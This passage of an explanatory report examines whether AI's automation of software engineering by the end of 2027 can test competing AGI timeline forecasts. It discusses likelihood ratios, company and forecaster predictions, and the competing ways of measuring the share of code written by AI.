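# Software engineering automation as a test between early and late AGI timelines

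## What the test is and what it is meant to separate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. Informed people's timelines differ by decades, and most of the events that would show who is right are too far off to inform decisions made now. Software engineering offers earlier evidence because some of the conflicting predictions about it can be checked by the end of 2027.

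The test is meant to distinguish between two forecasts. The insider forecast, common among AI company leaders and some specialist forecasters, is that AI will largely automate coding by about the end of 2027 or soon after. The generalist forecast, common among forecasters who neither specialise nor have a stake in AI, is that AI will assist programmers gradually and that humans will still do most engineering work through 2027. People who hold the insider forecast generally expect AGI earlier than those who hold the generalist forecast. Many in the generalist group are superforecasters, people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. In a pilot survey, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the label for people who had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or had forecast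 very accurately on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

"Early" and "late" are imprecise terms. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) counted any timeline under 30 years as short when sorting the people interviewed about AI risk, and much of today's argument would fit within that range. Timelines also depend on which event people are forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters and a worried group of domain experts both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

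People tracking AI progress watch software first partly because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, which provides plenty to measure. Their results are also fairly easy to check because a program runs or crashes and its tests pass or fail. Software has particular relevance to the timelines debate because AI companies build AI by writing software, so AI that writes software well might help build its own successors. Automating tax law, by contrast, would do little to speed up the development of the next AI system. METR notes that under some economic models, automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, and that other people doubt effects on that scale.

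### How software gets made

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which also records the history of changes. Work usually starts with an issue, a written report of a fault or a request for something new. Suppose an online shop's customers in New Zealand complain that their invoices carry yesterday's date. Before anyone writes any code, someone has to decide whether this is a fault, how urgent it is, and whether invoices should show the date where the customer lives or the date where the shop pays tax.

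A programmer then finds where the date comes from, reads enough of the surrounding code to see what else depends on it, and changes perhaps four lines. She writes a test, a small program that feeds the code a known input and checks the output, and runs it with the project's older tests to see whether she has broken anything else. She submits her work as a pull request, a proposed change to the project. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, reviews it. He may send it back, asking why she made the fix in the invoice page when six other pages use the same faulty date function. Once he is satisfied, he merges it into the project. Customers keep seeing the wrong date until the company releases a new version, and then someone has to watch for problems the tests missed.

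A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files, and runs commands and tests over many steps without a human typing code. This work comes after deciding what to build and before reviewing and releasing the result. A large part of the difference between the early and late forecasts is how far agents can also take over those other stages.

The share of a developer's week spent "writing code" depends on what is counted as writing code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 and divided their work into sixteen activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, meetings 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. The exact figure for coding deserves little weight because the developers estimated their own hours, only 8% of those invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push. Brandebusemeyer,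 Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, observed 22 developers at the software company SAP. In the answers they collected, writing code accounted for 29% of work time, meetings 17%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%.

Wider definitions of coding give very different numbers. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that both put coding at 16% of developers' time, and a study that puts it above 60% by including adjacent work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In another study it cites, researchers observed 78 professionals and found that they spent about 58% of their working time understanding programs. The research programme DORA, which studies how organisations deliver software, asks in its *Survey Questions* about reliance on AI for more than two dozen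 work tasks, including "writing new code" and "modifying existing code".

If writing code fills 11% of a programmer's week, and AI cuts that to nothing while everything else takes as long as before, she gets about 12% more done. If it fills 29%, the gain is 41%, and at 60% she gets two and a half times as much done. So even if AI writes all of a company's code, the company's output could rise modestly or hugely. The time spent on other work could also change. Programmers do much of their reading in order to write code, and might stop if nobody needed to understand the code afterwards, but they would still have to read if somebody is responsible for it.

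The available measures touch this process at different points:

- The share of code written by AI is the fraction of new or merged code that a company or researcher attributes to AI, and it depends on what they count and how they assign authorship.
- Issue benchmarks give an AI system a real issue from a repository and check, usually with tests, whether its change resolves the problem.
- Randomized productivity trials let chance decide who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. This guards against a selection effect, the bias that arises when the people or tasks that enter a study differ from those that stay out.
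- Counts of finished software, such as releases, look at what comes out at the far end.
- Studies inside AI companies ask how much of the research AI does and whether the research goes faster.

A further measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

### What makes an outcome informative

An outcome can be impressive and still tell an observer almost nothing about which forecast is right. What counts is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the outcome under one view divided by its probability under the other. The further the ratio is from 1, the better the outcome separates the views. In the account of Bayesian reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, these ratios carry the full import of the evidence, which has no other route by which to change how two hypotheses compare.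 The rule is short:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 3 for the insider forecast against the generalist one, a probability of 25%. (All the numbers here are invented.) She picks an outcome to watch, and judges that it has a 60% chance of happening if the insider forecast is right and a 15% chance if the generalist forecast is. The ratio of these chances is 4, so if the outcome happens, her odds become 4 to 3 and her probability for the insider forecast rises to 57%. If she had instead picked an outcome with a 95% chance under the insider forecast and an 85% chance under the generalist one, the ratio would be about 1.12, and seeing it happen would raise her probability only from 25% to 27%.

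Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* notes that this gives a better feel for the strength of evidence. On that scale, a single outcome with a ratio of 4 counts as much as about twelve independent outcomes with a ratio of 1.12. A year of steady good news about AI coding can therefore be weak evidence if both sides expected it. In METR's pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, the experts and the superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

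The observer also updates when an outcome does not happen. If the 60%-or-15% outcome does not happen, the ratio is 40 ÷ 85 and her probability falls from 25% to about 14%. If the 95%-or-85% outcome does not happen, it falls further, to 10%, but at the start she gave that only a one-in-eight chance. McCaslin and colleagues account for this in a measure they call value of information, which weights the size of an update by the chance of the event behind it. A simple version is the average distance the observer's probability moves, which is about 17 percentage points for the 60%-or-15% outcome and less than 4 for the 95%-or-85% outcome.

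If several outcomes are independent under each view, their ratios multiply, so two outcomes with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16 and take the observer from 25% to 84%. But a single new model might raise both a company's share of AI-written code and its count of pull requests in the same month. If the rise in pull requests was certain to follow from the rise in AI-written code, it adds no evidence, and she should stay at 57%. Most real pairs of coding measures probably fall somewhere between these extremes, though nobody knows exactly where.

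The ratio also depends on assumptions about what a benchmark measures, so people who disagree about those assumptions will assign different ratios to the same score. Both forecasts could be wrong, too. For example, AI might write nearly all code by 2027 while engineers spend just as many hours specifying and checking it, which fits neither forecast well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a probability calculated from a list of hypotheses is only an upper limit if the list may be incomplete. The observer's 57% therefore assumes that one of the two forecasts is true.

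### From coding to AGI

Drawing a conclusion about AGI from a coding measure takes two inferences, which people often treat as one. The first is that the observations show AI has automated coding, and the second is that automated coding means AGI will come sooner. Someone can accept either inference and reject the other.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, defines the end point of coding automation as a milestone it calls the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so a company could reach this point and keep every engineer, and a count of jobs would not reveal it. To predict the date, the project originally relied on METR's time horizons for coding tasks. It had to judge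 how long a horizon an automated coder would need, because the measurements do not determine this.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) makes the case for expecting automated coding to lead to AGI. This earlier forecast used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast predicted that such a system would substantially speed up AI progress. Researchers have ideas, turn them into code, run experiments and read the results, and faster coding shortens part of that loop.

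Faster coding does not necessarily speed up AI development by the same factor, so this section distinguishes three quantities. A coding speed-up is the time a coding task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output across coding and other work. An R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of a company's AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as on researchers. If coding were a fifth of a researcher's week, a coding speed-up of 10 would give a researcher uplift of only about 1.2, and the R&D speed-up could be smaller still if researchers had to wait for chips to run experiments.

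Even forecasters with early timelines think much more progress is needed after coding is automated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the automated coder and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) as separate milestones. Progress from one to the other depends heavily on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. One of the model's two main forecasters said in a comment for the AI Futures Project that the rate at which AI improves at research taste is by far the most important parameter for this period. Using his estimate of that rate in his colleague's version of the model lengthens the gap between the two milestones from 1 year to 1.75 years, and coding data provide little evidence about which estimate is better.

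Automated coding could also be evidence about AGI without causing it, since methods that succeed at programming might succeed elsewhere. But code is easy to check, which weakens this argument. Developers can train an AI system on millions of programs that pass or fail a test, and they have nothing comparable for management or choosing a research direction, so coding may be one of the fields where current methods work best.

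A coding result changes the probability of AGI by a given year less than it changes the probability of automated coding, because the inference from automated coding to AGI is also uncertain. Suppose an observer thinks AGI by some given year has a 60% chance if AI largely automates coding by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance if it does not. If her probability of automated coding rises from 25% to 57%, her probability of AGI by that year rises from 30% to 43%. For a more sceptical observer, who puts the two chances at 30% and 20%, the same change would raise the probability of AGI by about three points. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration found a similarly limited effect on a related question. Its participants spent eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds about existential catastrophe from AI, and they expected one of the best they found to close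 about 5% of the gap between the groups. The Institute remarks that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

A negative result supports a firmer conclusion than a positive one, at least about the near term. Most people define AGI to include the ability to do a software engineer's job, so if AI plainly cannot do that job at the end of 2027, AGI has not arrived by then, whatever one believes about research taste or chips. After a positive result, the date of AGI would still depend on AGI's other requirements.

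## Stating what each side expects by the end of 2027

The claim that "AI will largely automate coding" doesn't specify whose coding, how much of it or by what date. Some forecasters have named an event and a date that an outsider could check at the end of 2027, while others have made predictions so vague that almost any outcome would fit.

### Predictions and targets from the AI companies

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months, around March 2026, AI might be producing "essentially all of the code".

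Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether he was right depends on both. He did say that programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to code that others had written, and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to take over these "islands" eventually, but gave no date. Someone who holds the generalist forecast could therefore accept the 90% figure without changing their mind about anything else.

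At the same event Amodei made a broader prediction that does cover the islands. He was 70% or 80% confident that in two, three or maybe four years AI would do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. That window runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so the end of 2027 is too early to prove him wrong. In January 2025 he had made a stronger prediction, quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That would include software engineering, and the prediction could be judged at the end of 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to restate Anthropic's prediction in falsifiable terms. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true but gives the company some credit for making one at all.

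According to Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, OpenAI announced two targets in a livestream in late October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for the more advanced system and presented both dates as what the company expected. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more careful, calling March 2028 an internal goal that OpenAI might completely fail to reach, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). A company can set a target it has only a 30% chance of meeting, so it is hard to say how much a miss would count against anyone's forecast.

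OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had met this goal, by its own measurements. It describes the automated researcher more loosely, as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment research. That description sets no threshold, so outsiders may find it hard to tell in March 2028 whether OpenAI has such a system.

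### The superhuman coder and the argument about its date

*AI 2027*, a scenario dated April 2025, defines its coding milestone numerically. Dan Schwarz, whose forecasting company FutureSearch co-wrote the project's timelines forecast, gives the full definition. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include programming an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running.

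In the scenario, this superhuman coder arrives in 2027, one of the most likely years in the forecasters' models. But if a forecaster thinks a milestone may come soon but could also take decades, the most likely year can fall well before the median, the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. After allowing for factors outside the models, Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2040. Eli Lifland's median was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033, and both their intervals extended beyond 2050.

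On these forecasts, the absence of a superhuman coder at the end of 2027 would have been only weak evidence for FutureSearch over Jurkovic. Jurkovic's median implied at least a 50% chance that none would exist by then, while FutureSearch's interval, which began in 2027, implied at most about a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio of Jurkovic to FutureSearch is therefore at least 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56, so an observer who began with even odds between them would still give Jurkovic at least 36%. The arrival of a superhuman coder by then would have been stronger evidence for Jurkovic, since FutureSearch gave it only a little over a 10% chance.

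FutureSearch accepted most of the other forecasters' method. Both started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of day-long AI research tasks, and roughly agreed about it. They then estimated how long AI would need to get from there to the full definition, and here FutureSearch expected every stage to take longer:

| Stage after matching humans on RE-Bench | AI Futures forecasters | FutureSearch |
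|---|---|---|
| Changing over 20,000 lines in projects of up to 500,000 lines | 3 months | 11 months |
| Doing this from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 4.5 months | 18.3 months |
| Working across projects, with the required speed and cost | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Overcoming unforeseen difficulties | 4.3 months | 14.7 months |

The stages add up to about 18 months on one side and 58 on the other. Schwarz calls work without tests the biggest crux. Without tests, it is unclear where training feedback would come from on a task that takes a person six months, and researchers might need about six months to produce or check each training example. FutureSearch doubted that a trend in small changes could be extended to large projects, which involve a different kind of change. It expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters started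 from about fiftyfold. It also thought that teams of agents would struggle to communicate and agree on priorities, as teams of engineers do.

FutureSearch (2025) restated its slower forecast six months after *AI 2027* appeared. Anyone can look for evidence on its argument about tests before a superhuman coder exists, by comparing how AI does when someone supplies the tests and when nobody does.

### How the automated coder forecasts moved in 2026

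The AI Futures Project later replaced the superhuman coder with the less demanding automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. Its April 2026 update moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both medians fall after 2027, so Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without an automated coder, and that outcome would not refute their April forecasts.

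In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward slightly and added a new way of reaching them. Unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, they turned to the coding speed-up at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get the part that AI adds, and assume that this part doubles at regular intervals:

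Months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. The team derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same formula with his doubling time would give spring 2030. A modest change in the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the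 forecast from before the end of 2027 to after it.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from the leading AI company's revenue, and found that revenue, speed-up and time horizon all led to similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the key numbers for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. The project also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found progress running at roughly 70–90% of its pace. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, lower than the model's 70%, which he felt was too confident.

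Three months later the team's view changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The main reason for the change was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

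An AI that can replace researchers has to be able to do their coding, so this forecast also implies an automated coder by the end of 2027. The authors can no longer expect there not to be one by then. Their forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, which may not hold. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies do slow down, the forecast no longer applies, and the outcome in 2027 can't be used to judge it. Scoring the forecast therefore requires specifying beforehand how long and how widespread a slowdown would have to be to meet that exception.

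Zvi Mowshowitz, who also has early timelines, welcomed the direction of the change in *Quickly, There's No Time* but kept his own probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's predictions are also hard to interpret without the month they were made, because they have changed quickly. Within about a year, Kokotajlo went from expecting an automated coder in late 2029 to expecting something more capable in 2027.

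### What the generalist side has put into numbers

The most complete set of numerical forecasts on this side comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since June 2025. In the first three rounds, the panel's experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The Institute also asked 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public the same questions.

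One early question described scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave this a 23% chance, and gave 28% to a "slow" scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. That leaves about half for something in between.

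The 23% is the experts' probability for a whole package of achievements by 2030, and outdoing software engineers is only one of them. Someone who thought AI was very likely to master programming but very unlikely to cure cancer should have given the package a low number. The average expert could not consistently give the package more than 23% by the end of 2027, since it can hardly be more likely by then than by 2030, but could give software engineering alone a higher probability.

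The same problem affects the panel's AGI dates more strongly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Institute reported a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. A panellist could expect AI to surpass software engineers in 2028 and still answer 2050 because they expect it to take that long to surpass judges or diplomats.

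*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's fourth round (20 November to 20 December 2025), comes closer to the subject and includes one forecast for the end of 2027. The Institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Three such companies by then would greatly surprise the panel. Their absence would be very little evidence for either side, because a company needs customers and contracts as well as code, and many people with the insider forecast would not expect three such companies by then either.

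The panel also forecast hiring at the 15 top technology companies. People with no more than a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the low figure and others blamed the economy, so the forecast could prove accurate without showing who was right about coding.

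Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers an argument rather than numerical forecasts like LEAP's. They compare AI with electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations take much longer to adopt a technology and reorganise around it than inventors take to produce it. They also expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. AI could write nearly every line of code by the end of 2027 without contradicting their view, provided that engineers were still busy deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. A company that dismissed its engineers and carried on as before would be much harder to reconcile with their view.

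### An early result from LEAP's coding question

One LEAP forecast about coding came true years early. The panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of self-contained programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The small size of the test makes this less dramatic. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard section had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem therefore counted for almost seven percentage points, and the median expert's 14% amounted to about two problems. The reader also noted that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 improved on their combined total by two. The problem set also changes over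 time, so later models may score lower on newer problems, although the Institute will not resolve the question below 33%.

Even so, the error fits a pattern, as the Institute had found in a September 2025 paper that experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks, two of them in mathematics and general knowledge. The panel's benchmark forecasts probably deserve less weight. But the panel may not be equally wrong about engineering jobs or company output, because a system can solve a contest problem without dealing with an unclear request, a large old codebase or a sceptical maintainer. The median also hides wide disagreement, since a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

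### Who actually holds each forecast

LEAP gives little evidence that people's jobs predict their timelines, although the names "insider" and "generalist" imply that they do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared four groups of experts (industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists) in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The four groups made broadly similar forecasts, but experts within each group disagreed widely.

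This is weaker evidence about the companies building the most advanced systems. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group's median could easily fail to reflect an unusual view among them. Staff at those companies who agreed to join a forecasting panel may also differ from their colleagues.

Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts. They predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%, so they tend to be more cautious than experts but don't form a separate camp. Not all of them are cautious, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Lifland as a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, yet he now expects automated research in 2027. LEAP's experts, whose medians represent the generalist forecast here, include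 some of the world's most cited AI scientists.

Company leaders do sit at one end, although they are spread out too. In January 2025 Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years, possibly the lower end of that. The two names are best understood as labels for forecasts, whoever happens to hold them, and the test should score the statements individually:

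| Statement | Holder | Date | What would count as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, March 2025 | June to September 2025 | AI wrote at least 90% of new code; he did not say whose |
| AI may write essentially all code | Amodei, March 2025 | About March 2026 | AI wrote nearly all new code, with people still specifying and designing |
| AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | Amodei, January 2025 | End of 2027 | AI outdoes nearly everyone in nearly every field, including all of software engineering |
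| Automated research intern | OpenAI | September 2026 | AI completes well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 | AI advances deep learning and alignment research under supervision; OpenAI gives no threshold |
| Superhuman coder | Jurkovic; Lifland; FutureSearch, all 2025 | Medians of 2028; 2030; 2033 | On 5% of its computing budget, a company can run 30 agents per research engineer, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
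| Automated coder | Kokotajlo; Lifland, both April 2026 | Medians of mid-2028; mid-2030 | An AI company would sooner lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | During 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI |
| "Rapid" progress | LEAP's average expert, 23% | 2030 | AI outcompetes any software engineer and achieves the scenario's other feats |
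| Three tiny companies worth $10 billion each | LEAP's median expert, 5% | End of 2027 | Three companies with at most five full-time employees report such valuations |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) scores of 14% and 33% | LEAP's median expert | 2026 and end of 2030 | The best AI system reaches the score; GPT-5.2 has reached 33% |
| AGI | LEAP's experts; superforecasters | Medians of 2050; 2047, if before 2100 | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

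## Measuring the share of code written by AI

Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. People still disagree about whether that happened, partly because he didn't specify how to measure the share. Companies and researchers measure it in several ways, so one project can truthfully report 50% or 92% for the same month's work.

### Ways of counting

The simplest measure comes from autocompletion, where a code editor proposes the next few words or lines and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke. The editor logs how many characters it inserted and how many the programmer typed, and the share is the inserted characters divided by the total. Because the editor counts characters at the moment of writing, the total includes text the programmer later deletes. The measure omits code written by agents that change files without going through the editor.

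A company whose programmers use agents can instead attribute each line that reaches its main repository to an agent or a person. To do this, it needs a record connecting the agent's work to the merged lines, and rules for awkward cases, such as a line that an agent wrote and a person altered, or a file that an ordinary program generated without AI.

Outsiders can't see those records, but many agents sign their commits (saved batches of changes) or pull requests, and anyone can count these signatures on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. A signature covers the whole batch, so a change counts entirely as AI-written even if the agent wrote only one line in fifty. Work from tools that leave no signature counts as human.

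Surveys can cover private code that outsiders can't inspect. But they rely on developers to estimate how much of their code AI wrote, which few of them track. The results also depend on how the question is worded, since AI can "significantly assist" with code that a person mostly wrote.

Researchers who don't want to rely on signatures or memory can train a classifier to judge from the style of a piece of code whether AI wrote it, then run it over public repositories. This method judges everyone's code by the same rule and works on old code too. The researchers have to correct for the classifier's mistakes, though. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 30% of the functions, the classifier will flag 27.5% of them (0.8 × 30% + 0.05 × 70%), and researchers who know both error rates can work back to 30%.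 But error rates measured on last year's AI models may not hold for this year's, which write differently.

A hypothetical project shows how widely the results of different counting rules can vary. The project merges 1,000 lines of code in a month. An agent wrote 600 of them, and a human then rewrote 100 of those. Autocompletion supplied 150, and a human typed the other 250. The AI also wrote 2,000 lines of scripts that people ran once and never merged.

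| What counts as written by AI | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that an agent wrote and nobody changed | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Those lines plus autocompletion | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| Every merged line that AI drafted, even if a human rewrote it | 750 ÷ 1,000 | 75% |
| Everything AI drafted, including the scripts | 2,750 ÷ 3,000 | 92% |

All four are defensible. The scripts have a large effect because they add 2,000 lines to both the AI's output and the total. If the project merged its 1,000 lines in ten pull requests and the agent signed every one, an outsider counting signatures would get 100%.

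### What the AI companies report

Since 2024, Google has reported the share of its new code that AI generates. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 25% for October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives around 30% for earlier in 2025. In April 2026 the chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that the share was 75% and that engineers had approved the code.

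None of these statements included a rule for counting AI-written code. Over the same eighteen months, Google's programmers began to move from tools that complete a line of code to agents that take on a task, so the company may have changed what it counts. Even if it didn't, each percentage point of AI-written code probably replaced less human effort in 2024 than in 2026.

Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports Pichai's view that the share of code written by AI no longer means much, because AI now influences nearly every line Google ships. He instead cited a 30% rise in code submissions, and a one-third fall in submissions that engineers had to undo, in the four weeks after Google introduced an AI system called Argon. These figures measure results, but a before-and-after comparison over four weeks can't show how much of the change AI caused.

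Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had told a podcast that the figure was "90%-plus", according to TechSpot.

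Anthropic explains the difference between the two figures in a footnote to its report. The leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production, the code that runs the company's products and systems. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, partly because its attribution records have gaps. Ordinary programs generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth of the total.

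The newest Anthropic figure is higher but less precise. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. An amended version also includes the figure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

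A prospectus deserves more trust than a podcast because investors can sue over false statements in it. But as Infobae points out, the document doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't give the amount of code that reaches production without human edits. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics. The figure also promotes a product that Anthropic sells.

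Individual engineers tend to give higher numbers than their employers. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's, while a company spokesperson put Anthropic's share at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). The same article quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as Roon, who had also stopped writing code, but that is only one researcher, and OpenAI's overall share could be well below 100%.

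TechSpot collected claims from other technology companies of about 50% at Robinhood, 60% at Airbnb and more than 65% at Snap. At the financial company Chime, the share of shipped code that involved AI rose from 29% to 84% in four months. Some of these companies count new code, and others count shipped code or anything AI assisted with. Targets may distort the numbers further. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. An engineer whose employer wants a higher share can raise it by having an agent make changes she could have typed faster herself.

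### Surveys and public code

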